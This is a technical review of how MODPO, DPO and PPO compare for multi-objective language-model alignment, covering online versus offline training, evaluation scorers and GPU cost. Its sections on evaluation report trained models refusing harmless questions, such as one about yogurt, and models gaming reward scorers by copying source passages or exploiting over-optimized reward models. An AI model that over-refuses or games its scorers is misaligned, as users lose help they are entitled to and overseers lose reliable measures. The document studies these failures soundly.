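Xu and colleagues prove that every model PPO can reach by optimising a reward model fitted to the preference pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that some models that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO cannot reach. These include models that favour responses missing from the data, a weakness that Song and colleagues also describe in their coverage theorems. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also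 scored some of the missing responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online and offline training have the same set of optima, however poor the coverage, if the reward model and the language model can represent the same rewards and training finds the optimum. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' theorem, but the two theorems rest on different assumptions about the reward model. Xu and colleagues use an example like the one behind the coverage theorems, where PPO would make DPO's mistake only if the reward model could give an unlimited score.

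The second theorem makes the gap puzzling. A reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences, and sampling from the language model adds none. The gap must therefore come from how training works in practice.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training by changing only the source of the responses. Both versions used the same loss from IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls the difference between a pair's log-ratios towards a fixed target. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges. The experiment did not include PPO, but it compared models at equal KL divergence.

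Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same divergence. The lead was largest for summarisation and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and for comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so tuning can't explain the lead. They then tested five explanations.

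| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The logged responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online model | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline models are worse at judging responses | Compare their accuracy on pairs with their win rates | The separate preference model is more accurate, but accuracy does not predict win rate |
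| The pairwise loss is at fault | Train only on the better response in each pair | The gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The models are too small | Increase them from 770 million to 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly |

The first test, which varied the order of the saved pairs, is the most informative. In their original order, the pairs reproduced the online run exactly, because the model saw the same data at the same points in training. Shuffling them a little did no harm, but shuffling them fully removed most of the benefit. The data therefore had to contain good responses, and the pairs also had to suit the model at the time it trained on them.

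This doesn't refute the coverage theorems, since the strictest of them require data on every possible response, which no online run collects. Coverage also explained more in two of the variations. Shuffled online data worked about as well as online training with the loss that uses only the better response, and with larger models it closed much of the gap on two of three tasks.

The most helpful offline change was taking at least one response in each pair from the starting model. Pairs from two later stages of an online run were worse training data, even though they contained better responses. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a similar recipe for research agents, with offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs that the starting model produced. The result also fits the safety data above, where training the starting model on safe responses from the dataset raised DPO's share of safe responses by 16.4 percentage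 points and PPO's by only 0.1. The data in Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments matched the starting model well, so the good results they report for MODPO may not carry over to datasets from other models.

Swamy and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call the generation-verification gap. Judging a summary is often simpler than writing a good one, so a reward model can learn a simple rule from a limited number of pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the models that are best under some simple rule. DPO trains the model directly on the pairs, and may produce one that fits them but corresponds to a complicated and mistaken rule. In controlled experiments on Reddit summaries, they used the DPO optimiser for both online and offline training, so that a difference in optimisers couldn't explain the results. They report evidence against three other explanations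 (better regularisation, easier optimisation through sampling, and reward models' ability to learn from a wider range of data), but accept that each may still play a part.

Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also finds that an explicit preference model is a key reason why repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline round. Zhang proposes training such a model first and then transferring its judgements to the language model offline. If that works well, it could provide much of the advantage of online training without new samples. But Tang and colleagues also used an explicit preference model to label their shuffled pairs, and offline training on those pairs still fell short of online training. The preference model and the timing of the samples probably each explain part of the gap.

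### Online DPO and occasional new samples

If old samples are the main weakness of DPO, it should do much better with new ones. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Every s training steps, they copied the latest parameters into the model that generates responses. At s = 1, training is fully online. If the parameters are never copied, all the responses come from the starting model and training is offline. In every version, a reward model, or an answer checker for mathematics, labelled the preference pairs.

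They compared these versions with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that doesn't use a value function. It generates several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average.

| Method | Mathematics accuracy (Math500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval, length-controlled) | Chat score (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 21.3 |
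| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.3 |
| DPO, new samples every 100 steps | 58.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DPO, new samples every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 59.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 55.0 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain in mathematics and a little under half of its gain on AlpacaEval. The test favoured offline training because the responses it trained on came from the starting model, the source that Tang and colleagues found most useful. Online DPO did at least as well as GRPO on these measures. With GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 as the judge, GRPO scored higher than online DPO on Arena-Hard, but both remained far above offline DPO.

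This experiment didn't include PPO, so it can't show that online DPO equals PPO, but it suggests that the pairwise loss is not the main problem, because the same loss did well or badly depending on how recent the samples were. On the measures in the table, refreshing the samples every ten steps was nearly as good as refreshing them at every step. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference training between offline DPO and full reinforcement learning. Online DPO has also beaten offline DPO in image generation, on all five measures in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026).

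New samples also correct mistakes that never appear in the logged pairs. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a model had to write audio settings in a fixed format. GRPO kept the format in every response even with no KL penalty, because any error immediately lowered its reward. DPO failed to keep the format when the penalty was weak. The task is narrow, but the same mechanism could let an offline model drift in ways that its preference pairs don't penalize.

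Refreshing the responses occasionally was not always enough for DPO to perform well. In the safety experiment of Xu and colleagues, four rounds of new responses raised the share of safe responses to 99.9%, but helpfulness stayed at −2.96, far below PPO's. Their iterative DPO solved 34.2% of introductory programming problems, less than the starting model's 38.6%, even though the preference labels, which came from test cases, were almost perfect. Their rounds were longer than the intervals in the later study, which may be why the results differ. Frequent sampling also caused difficulties for Lanchantin and colleagues, who report that DPO sometimes diverged suddenly and that refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable for chat.

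They also trained one model with online DPO on mathematics and chat together. It scored 57.3% on Math500, close to the 58.7% of a model trained only on mathematics. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate was 65.6%, compared with 62.8% for a model trained only on chat. The chat-only model's mathematics score had fallen to 35.0%, a loss that joint training avoided. But each prompt had only one kind of reward, whereas MODPO has to balance several qualities within the same response.

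### From one objective to several

None of these studies compares a range of weightings, so any conclusion about Pareto fronts drawn from them is an inference. There are reasons to think PPO's lead could either grow or shrink with several objectives.

One reason for a larger lead is distance from the starting model. Suppose that, for each prompt, two rewards follow a normal distribution under the starting model, each with variance 1 and with correlation ρ. For weights w and 1 − w, the optimal model's KL divergence is

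$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_{w}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{w^2 + (1-w)^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho}{2\beta^2}$$

With ρ = −0.65, roughly what Lee and colleagues measured for harmlessness and helpfulness, the divergence at either end of the front is nearly six times that in the middle. Models with extreme weights should therefore produce many responses unlike those in the logs, which come mostly from models close to the starting model. MODPO has the further problem that its loss becomes very steep when its main objective has little weight.

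Balanced weights keep the model closer to its starting point, but they bring back the problem from the earlier three-response example, where the best compromise was too rare to appear in the data. The safety experiment of Xu and colleagues looks like a real case of this. Offline DPO achieved either reasonable helpfulness or reasonable safety, while PPO found responses with both. This is the most relevant single-objective result for MODPO, though it comes from one dataset and relies on a merged label that MODPO wouldn't use.

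However, combined rewards are noisier. With the same correlation, the spread of the combined reward at equal weights is 42% of a single reward's spread. If the two scorers make independent errors of equal size, the spread of the combined error is 71% of a single scorer's. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 60% of its value with one objective. MODPO's margin also contains errors, but PPO should exploit more of them because it searches for high scores.

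Using a single penalty β for the whole front may also hurt PPO more than MODPO. The best β probably changes with the weights, since the spread of the combined reward does. In dialogue, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced PPO's score by 0.091 and DPO's by 0.012. If MODPO is as insensitive to β as DPO, an experiment that tunes β at one weighting and reuses it elsewhere will understate PPO's best performance and narrow the measured gap.

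Zhang argues that explicit reward models account for part of the advantage of online training. If so, MODPO should recover some of that advantage, because it uses reward models to compute its margin, although it never uses them to search for new responses. A developer might then choose the quality that is hardest to score separately as the main objective.

A larger gap seems more likely if PPO is well tuned at every weighting, especially where few logged responses satisfy both objectives. Published multi-objective PPO baselines are rarely tuned that thoroughly, so even if MODPO ties with one of them, better-tuned PPO could still beat it substantially. The gap could be small when the logged responses come from the starting model and the objectives conflict only mildly.

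A semi-online version of MODPO would test this more directly. For each weighting, the current model would periodically write new responses, reward models would score them on every objective, and the best and worst by weighted score would form the next training pairs. This would require a reward model for the main objective too, and it would resemble MO-ODPO with a separate model for each weighting. If refreshing the pairs every ten steps moved the front outward as much as it raised chat scores in the single-objective experiment, old samples would be the main reason for MODPO's shortfall. If the front did not move, the reward models or the conflict between objectives would more likely be the cause.

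## How results depend on who scores the responses

The same responses can form different Pareto fronts under different scorers, so whether MODPO matches PPO depends partly on the scorer. Researchers use four kinds: the reward models used in training, held-out reward models, language models prompted to judge, and people.

| Scorer | Method it tends to favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward model | PPO | PPO raises this score directly, even where the score is wrong |
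| Held-out reward model | The method that exploited its training scorers less, possibly MODPO | Errors peculiar to the training scorers no longer earn points |
| Model judge | The method with longer or more polished responses | Judges often mistake length and style for quality |
| People | Neither, if both methods learned from the same labels | People's judgements are what the labels record, though with noise |

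### Scores from the training reward models

PPO trains a model to produce responses that its reward models score highly, so a test with the same reward models mostly measures how well PPO optimized those scores. MODPO uses reward models only for its margins and learns its main objective from the preference pairs. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues similarly that reward scores alone are not enough to judge DPO, because it doesn't explicitly learn to rank responses by reward.

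Shen and colleagues and He and colleagues nevertheless scored MODPO and PPO with reward models used in training, as did Zhou and colleagues in their question-answering experiments. The main objective in the question-answering experiments was people's overall preference between answers. Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model on those preferences for PPO, then used it to score both methods. This gave PPO an advantage, yet MODPO had the better fronts, so the choice of scorer can't explain MODPO's lead. The most likely reason is a poor PPO run, as in the experiment of Shen and colleagues, so the result gives little information about what well-tuned PPO could do.

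MODPO can exploit these scorers too. When overall preference had little weight, its models sometimes copied passages from the source text. Copying avoids factual errors and omissions, so the factuality and completeness scorers reward it, but a reader who asked a question may not want a copied passage as the answer.

### How over-optimization works

When a model trains against an imperfect scorer, its measured score can keep rising after the real quality of its responses has started to fall, which is called reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward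 model and tracked its scores from both that model and the gold model.

The small model's score rose throughout, while the gold score rose and then fell. For PPO, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where α and γ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller γ and about the same α, which matters a great deal for the peak. If α is 1, for example, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

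Part of the effect comes from selecting responses that the scorer happens to overrate. If the scorer's error is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed, the share of a measured gain that is real equals the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. Gao and colleagues note that this selection alone would never make the true reward fall, so other kinds of error must also be involved when it does.

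With several objectives, this effect changes the shape of the front, because combined rewards are noisier at balanced weights. If each scorer's error has half the variance of the true reward, two thirds of a measured gain is real when all the weight is on one objective. At equal weights, the real share falls to about 41% if the true rewards have a correlation of −0.65. Scoring with the reward models used in training would then exaggerate the middle of the front more than its ends.

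Zhou and colleagues used a design like Gao's in one of their safety experiments. They used two public reward models, trained on the full BeaverTails data, to relabel a subset of 10,000 pairs and later to score the finished models. PPO used separate reward models trained on the new labels, so neither method optimised the final scorers directly. This is the fairest scoring in the MODPO paper, and under it MODPO did at least as well as PPO. Its weakness is that any quirk of the two public models is treated as correct.

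A shortage of data may also have hurt PPO. About 8,000 of the relabelled pairs were used for training. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and kept improving with more data. MODPO learned from the same pairs, but the shortage probably hurts PPO more because PPO optimizes against a weak reward model.

Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses gave a KL divergence of about 10, and PPO needed far more divergence for the same improvement. They conclude that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare how much two algorithms have optimised. It still shows how far each model has drifted, but a plot of held-out scores against training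 scores is a more direct check for over-optimisation.

In their PPO runs, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters.

### Offline training is not immune

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results also get worse with too much training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

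For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. When the KL penalty was weak, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and got worse as training continued. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was less affected, especially with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' curve for PPO fitted these win rates well, but their curve for best-of-n sampling, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The fit therefore shows that DPO has a peak like the other methods, but not that it deteriorates in the same way as PPO or at the same rate.

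DPO's training statistics don't reliably show when to stop training, so a developer needs an outside scorer. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate among models of the same size. Zhou and colleagues tested their models every tenth of an epoch and used the same scorer to choose which results to plot and to grade them. They plotted only the results that lay on a Pareto front, so their plots don't show any later decline.

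More recently, *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in safety training, where DPO still overfits severely, partly because the model understands one response in a pair better than the other. Their remedy adjusts how strongly training acts on each response. They don't measure over-optimization as Gao and colleagues did, but their finding gives no reason to think that offline safety training has become robust.

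MODPO can overfit the preference labels for its main objective, as DPO does, and it can learn the errors of the reward models in its margin. But it learns only the errors they make on logged responses, while PPO can find new responses that its reward models overrate.

### Re-scoring with unseen reward models

Lee and colleagues checked whether their Pareto fronts depended on the training reward models. They rescored each method's existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness, using one new reward model per objective. The front of MAESTRO, their single-model PPO method, remained ahead of the others on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. RiC, the supervised method, fell well inside the fronts of the reinforcement learning methods.

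RiC collapsed even though it does not search for high scores. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learns to reproduce the behaviour of particular scorers because it trains on responses labelled with their scores. Its collapse is evidence against the view that PPO always loses most when the scorer changes.

No MODPO model was re-scored, so the result leaves the question open for DPO-type methods. MODPO and RiC both use supervised training, but MODPO trains only on logged responses, while RiC also generates new ones in a later stage. MODPO learns its main objective from preference labels and never aims at a target score. If re-scored, it might keep its position on the main objective but fall behind on the margin objectives. Anyone who still has the outputs of both methods could test this without new training.

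The new scorers also showed that the training reward model for harmlessness gave high scores to needless refusals. When harmlessness had most of the weight, models trained on HH-RLHF refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The held-out reward model gave such refusals low scores, and the two models' scores for the same response could differ in sign. Under the new scorers, the half of every HH-RLHF front closest to the harmlessness end got worse on both objectives.

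The training scorer was trained on the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, where a refusal is probably the safer response in most pairs. If so, DPO could also learn to favor needless refusals from the same pairs, without any reward model. The training scorer's high scores for needless refusals may also explain some of the strong conflict that Lee and colleagues measured between harmlessness and helpfulness, since these scores will often disagree with those of a scorer that rewards detailed answers.

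Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct, but that isn't true of every prompt. For example, their model refused a BeaverTails question about hunting for fun.

### Model judges

Model judges don't necessarily share the reward models' errors, but they add their own. Position bias makes a judge favor the first or second response in a pair. Showing each pair in both orders cancels most of this bias. It doesn't remove length bias, the tendency to favor longer responses, because changing the order doesn't change the lengths.

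Response length matters here because DPO tends to exploit it. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO's responses kept getting longer after their true win rate stopped improving. In their own experiments, length explained more of DPO's implicit reward in small models and in models that stayed close to their starting point. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not stop over-optimization.

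The judge's instructions can favor longer responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses a GPT-4 prompt from the Safe RLHF code that asks for ratings of harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail. With this prompt, the paper's own method, HC-RLHF, beat Safe RLHF on 35% of questions, lost on 20% and tied on 45%. When GPT-4 judged a set of test responses on helpfulness alone, HC-RLHF won 57%, lost 29% and tied 14%. The two tests also used different questions, so the wording may not explain the whole change. The percentages in the first test are consistent with a set of 83 questions, which would mean 29 wins and 17 losses, a difference small enough to be chance.

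Harmlessness scores depend most on how refusals are treated. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider only harmlessness and to check for prejudice, illegality, insults and breaches of privacy. A bare refusal has none of these, so it should score very well. Under the rubric in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a study of models that also handle images, a bare refusal scores 0 unless it offers a useful next step or tries to reduce the harm. A model that refuses everything would therefore be at the top of the harmlessness axis under the first rubric and near the bottom under the second.

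A rubric that gives no credit for bare refusals could change the order of MODPO and PPO at the harmless end of the front. PPO was slightly better on harmlessness in the relabelled safety experiment, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that refusing is an easy strategy to find with reinforcement learning. If they are right, the rubric would remove some of PPO's advantage.

Safety classifiers have a similar limitation. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tests an offline method that concentrates on the first tokens of each response. On 500 harmful instructions, the share of responses that the classifier Llama Guard judged safe rose from 45.2% to 82.1% for one model. The paper's explanation is that safe and unsafe responses usually differ from the start, for example in whether they open with a refusal. Because the test uses only harmful instructions,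 it can't show whether the model also refuses harmless questions.

The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking, as it did for online DPO and GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. Zhou and colleagues used different judges for their two objectives. They used an older GPT-3.5 model to judge helpfulness because rating the helpfulness of responses to red-team prompts violated GPT-4's content policy. Their MODPO front was better than PPO's under these judges, but the judges used for the two axes of the plot may have different biases.

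### Agreement with people, and human evaluations

*Safe RLHF* has people and GPT-4 compare the same models on both objectives. Its method trains with PPO and automatically adjusts the weight on harmlessness to keep average harm below a limit. The evaluators chose between pairs of responses, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings. The table shows the gain from the starting model, Alpaca, to the model after three rounds of training. The percentages are the win rates expected from the Elo ratings.

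| Quality | Gain according to GPT-4 | Gain according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 245 points (80%) | 364 points (89%) |
| Harmlessness | 268 points (82%) | 238 points (80%) |

The paper calls the two sets of ratings almost consistent. Both show large improvements in helpfulness and harmlessness, but the larger gain was in harmlessness according to GPT-4 and in helpfulness according to people. A judge with errors of this size could easily recognise a large improvement over Alpaca and still misrank two similar Pareto fronts.

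In Xu and colleagues' comparison of DPO and PPO, GPT-4 and people agreed more closely, and both preferred PPO by similar margins. They may still have disagreed on individual prompts, and the test had only one objective.

Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* also marked whether each response was safe. The share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for Alpaca to 2.45% after the third round of training. This is strong evidence that PPO can make a model safer and more helpful as judged by people, but the study did not compare PPO with an offline method.

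The paper also compares its method, which adjusts the weighting of helpfulness and harm automatically, with ordinary multi-objective PPO at seven fixed weightings. Extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even moderate weights did worse than the automatic adjustment. Only GPT-4 judged this comparison, so there are no human ratings of the multi-objective PPO front.

Several offline methods have since taken up the same problem of being helpful within a safety limit:

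- SACPO trains for helpfulness first and then trains the resulting model for safety, as *BSO* (2026) describes.
- SafeDPO uses yes-or-no safety labels. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them before training. It also adds a margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. *BSO* points out that this margin is a heuristic and doesn't follow from the objective, unlike the margin in MODPO.
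- C-DPO adjusts the balance between helpfulness and safety during training, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

SafeDPO learns safety from labels in the data. Scoring it with the reward and cost models that Safe RLHF optimised would favour Safe RLHF, so human ratings would be especially useful for comparing the two.

Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation of their original MODPO paper. Human evaluation would not give a perfectly clear answer either, because raters disagree. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference. Raters should therefore judge each objective separately, even if the goal is to find out which model is better overall.

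### A fair protocol

A comparison that is fair to both methods could work as follows:

1. Train MODPO and PPO from the same starting model, on the same preference pairs and at the same weights. Use the same reward models for MODPO's margins and for the matching parts of PPO's reward.
2. Tune both methods with equal effort, and choose their checkpoints with a separate reward model on validation prompts. The final scorers should play no part in this choice.
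3. Score the chosen models with the training reward models and with at least two held-out reward models per objective, trained on different data. Report KL divergence and response length for every model.
4. Include harmless prompts that sound risky and ordinary ones like the yogurt question. Report refusals on these separately from refusals of harmful requests.
5. Have a model judge compare MODPO and PPO responses directly at each weight. Give it a separate prompt for each objective, show every pair in both orders, and correct for length.
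6. Have people compare a random sample of the same pairs without knowing which method produced which response. Check how often the judge agrees with them on individual pairs.

Human evaluation needs a fairly large sample. If two raters agree 69% of the time and make independent errors at the same rate, each is right about 81% of the time. A true lead of 60 to 40 would then appear as roughly 56 to 44. A study would need a little over 500 comparisons without ties, for each objective at each weight, to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% significance level. Five weights and two objectives would take more than 5,000. If fewer ratings are available, it would be better to concentrate them at equal weights and near the harmless end than to spread them over the whole front, because over-optimization and needless refusals are most likely to change the result there.

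## Training cost in GPU hours

MODPO trains a model in a little under a third of the GPU hours that PPO needs, where one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on Nvidia A100 processors with 80 GB of memory, training low-rank adapters on 7-billion-parameter models.

| Task | MODPO | Multi-objective PPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alignment | 4.0 ± 0.1 | 13.8 ± 0.7 | 3.45 |
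| Long-form question answering | 9.4 ± 0.2 | 34.0 ± 0.5 | 3.6 |

The ratio of GPU hours between the two methods is nearly the same for both tasks, although question answering allowed responses of up to 400 tokens and safety only 128. On a machine with eight GPUs, training a safety model would take 30 minutes with MODPO and about 105 minutes with PPO.

### Where PPO's time goes

Zhou and colleagues say the offline method uses fewer GPU hours because it needs no sampling and no value function. A rough count of the computation suggests that skipping sampling saves the most.

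In this section, one unit is one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over a prompt and response. Updating the adapters takes about two units per response, one forward and one backward. In the safety experiments, MODPO processes two logged responses per prompt. Each prompt therefore takes about eight units, with four for the update, two for the reference model and two for the harmlessness scorer.

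If PPO generates one response per prompt, each prompt takes about seven units of arithmetic: one to generate the response, one for the reference model, two for the two reward models, one for a pass before the update, and two for the update. The total is about ten if the value function is a separate network of the same size.

The two methods therefore do a similar amount of arithmetic, but PPO took 3.45 times as long. This is probably because a GPU can process all the tokens of a logged response at once, but has to generate a new response one token at a time. Each generation step reads all the model's parameters from memory and does little calculation with them, so sampling takes far longer than its one unit of arithmetic suggests.

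Faster sampling would narrow the gap. If sampling takes a share s of PPO's time and new software makes it k times as fast, a safety run takes

$$13.8\left(1 - s + \frac{s}{k}\right)\ \text{GPU hours}$$

If sampling takes 60% of PPO's training time and is made 5 times faster, PPO would take 7.2 GPU hours, still 1.8 times as long as MODPO. Even if sampling were instant, PPO would match MODPO's 4.0 hours only if sampling had originally taken at least 71% of the time.

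Asynchronous training has some GPUs generate responses while others update the model. This shortens training time, but saves GPU hours only if the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. The responses also come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO tolerates a lag of ten steps well, but this doesn't show how much lag PPO would tolerate.

### Costs outside the published figures

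The MODPO figures exclude the training of margin reward models. The safety experiments used one margin reward model, which took a DPO run to train, and Zhou and colleagues say that such a run takes about as much compute as a MODPO run. A developer who wants one balanced model therefore needs two runs, or about 8 GPU hours. PPO needs 13.8 GPU hours plus the training of two reward models, so MODPO's advantage falls from a factor of 3.45 to nearer 1.7.

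PPO's reward models probably took little compute in this case, since they were linear layers on top of the starting model's internal representations. Larger reward models would add more to PPO's GPU hours.

Evaluation can also take a lot of computing. Zhou and colleagues tested each model every tenth of an epoch, so a full three-epoch run would have 30 tests. With about 500 test prompts in the relabelled safety experiment, that makes up to 15,000 generated responses. PPO would generate about 24,000 during training, at one response per prompt. Testing MODPO this often would therefore bring back much of the sampling it avoids in training, although PPO needs the same tests on top of its own sampling.

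Tuning multiplies the GPU hours that both methods need. For MO-ODPO, the online DPO method, Lee and colleagues list three learning rates, three weight distributions and two values of β, which would make 18 runs if they tried every combination. MODPO needs fewer GPU hours per run, which leaves more room for tuning. The 83 GPU hours that PPO needs for six safety models are enough for 20 MODPO runs, so a developer could try three settings at each of the six weights. Without tuning, PPO may produce a poor front, as the single-objective studies suggest, so comparing untuned runs probably understates the GPU hours needed for a good PPO front.

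Labelling costs don't clearly favour either method. Both can reuse public reward models, and both need human judgements for any objective that has none.

### The cost of a whole front

Training six safety models takes 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with PPO. MODPO therefore saves about 59 GPU hours, or a little over seven hours on a machine with eight GPUs. The MODPO total effectively includes the margin model, which is also the model at the harmlessness end of the front.

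For question answering, Zhou and colleagues used four weights for each of three pairs of objectives. Training a separate model for each of the twelve combinations would take 113 GPU hours with MODPO and 408 with PPO. The three pairs have the same target when all the weight is on overall preference, so one model could serve all three. That would leave ten models to train, which would take 94 GPU hours with MODPO and 340 with PPO.

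The GPU hours needed grow quickly with the number of objectives, because each weight vector needs its own model. If the weights move in steps of 0.1, two objectives have 11 weight vectors, three have 66 and four have 286. At the safety task's GPU hours per model, the 66 models for three objectives would take 264 GPU hours with MODPO and 911 with PPO. MODPO still needs fewer GPU hours per model, but neither method is practical for a fine grid over many objectives.

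He et al. trained MODPO at only one weight vector to save compute. At 4.0 A100 hours per run, the other ten models of an eleven-point front would have taken about 40 GPU hours. They used a single RTX A6000, a workstation card, so their runs may well have taken longer.

### PPO with one run for all the weights

The comparison changes when PPO doesn't need a separate training run for each weighting of the objectives. Lee and colleagues measured how many GPU hours six methods took to train on BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives and eleven weightings for evaluation. The last column shows each total divided by the 4.0 hours that a MODPO safety run took.

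| Method | GPU hours | Equivalent number of MODPO runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective PPO, eleven runs | 101.94 | 25.5 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 5.1 |
| Rewards-in-Context (RiC) | 20.12 | 5.0 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.78 | 4.7 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 4.6 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 2.2 |

Eleven MODPO runs would take 44 GPU hours. That is less than half as many as eleven PPO runs, but 2.4 times as many as Rewarded Soups and almost five times as many as MAESTRO, the PPO model that takes its weights from the prompt.

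The result is only a rough guide, because the two papers used different data, models and code. Zhou and colleagues trained on about 8,000 pairs for three epochs, while Lee and colleagues trained on 30,000 prompts for one epoch. Lee and colleagues also used much smaller reward models, based on GPT-2, and made four passes over each batch of PPO samples instead of one.

PPO's GPU time varies considerably between set-ups. With one response per prompt, PPO took about 0.58 GPU hours per thousand prompts in Zhou and colleagues' experiment and 0.31 in Lee and colleagues', although both used A100s and allowed up to 128 new tokens. MODPO took 0.17 GPU hours per thousand pairs. Compared with MODPO, the faster PPO set-up would use about 1.9 times as many GPU hours per example, instead of 3.45 times.

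Another way to combine the papers is to assume that MODPO would keep its 3.45-fold advantage in Lee and colleagues' set-up. A PPO run there took 9.27 hours on average, so a MODPO run would take about 2.7. MAESTRO would then take as long as 3.3 MODPO runs, and Rewarded Soups as long as 6.9. By either calculation, MAESTRO takes less time than MODPO once a developer wants four or more trade-offs.

MAESTRO took 8.95 hours and an ordinary PPO run took 9.27, but this small difference isn't good evidence that MAESTRO is faster. MAESTRO generates eight extra responses for every 64 it trains on, which should make it slightly slower. Shorter responses or ordinary variation in timing could explain the shorter time.

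RiC took more than twice as long to train as MAESTRO, even though it uses supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues trained it offline for 20,000 steps, then ran rounds that each generated 20,000 responses and trained for another 4,000 steps.

### Offline methods with one run for all the weights

Offline training can cover all the weights in one run too. Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *COS-DPO* (2025), train a single model with a weighted DPO loss, drawing new weights during training and passing them to the model through learned prefix tokens. They tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with 83,400 entries, using the same reproduced Alpaca model as Zhou and colleagues. These are the training times for an eleven-point front:

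| Method | Training runs | Time in seconds | Time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO loss, separate models | 11 | 94,156 | 26.2 |
| DPO soups | 2 | 17,139 | 4.8 |
| COS-DPO | 1 | 8,520 | 2.4 |

The three training times are almost identical per run, at 8,520 to 8,570 seconds, so teaching the model to follow the weights did not noticeably lengthen a run. The GPU hours are less certain. Ren and colleagues used eight A100s, so COS-DPO took about 19 GPU hours if the run used all eight and 2.4 if it used one. The ratios between the methods are safer to use than the absolute times.

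This test measured quality by the loss on preference pairs, so it doesn't show whether COS-DPO generates responses as good as those of separate models.

Ren and colleagues timed MODPO itself only on a web-search ranking task with five auxiliary objectives and very small networks. MODPO took 27,060 seconds, compared with 14,649 for separate models trained with a weighted DPO loss, 6,062 for DPO soups and 4,043 for COS-DPO. MODPO's parameter count matches sixteen networks, compared with eleven for the weighted loss, so its time probably includes training five single-objective networks for the margins. If those took as long to train as the five networks behind DPO soups, they account for 22% of MODPO's time.

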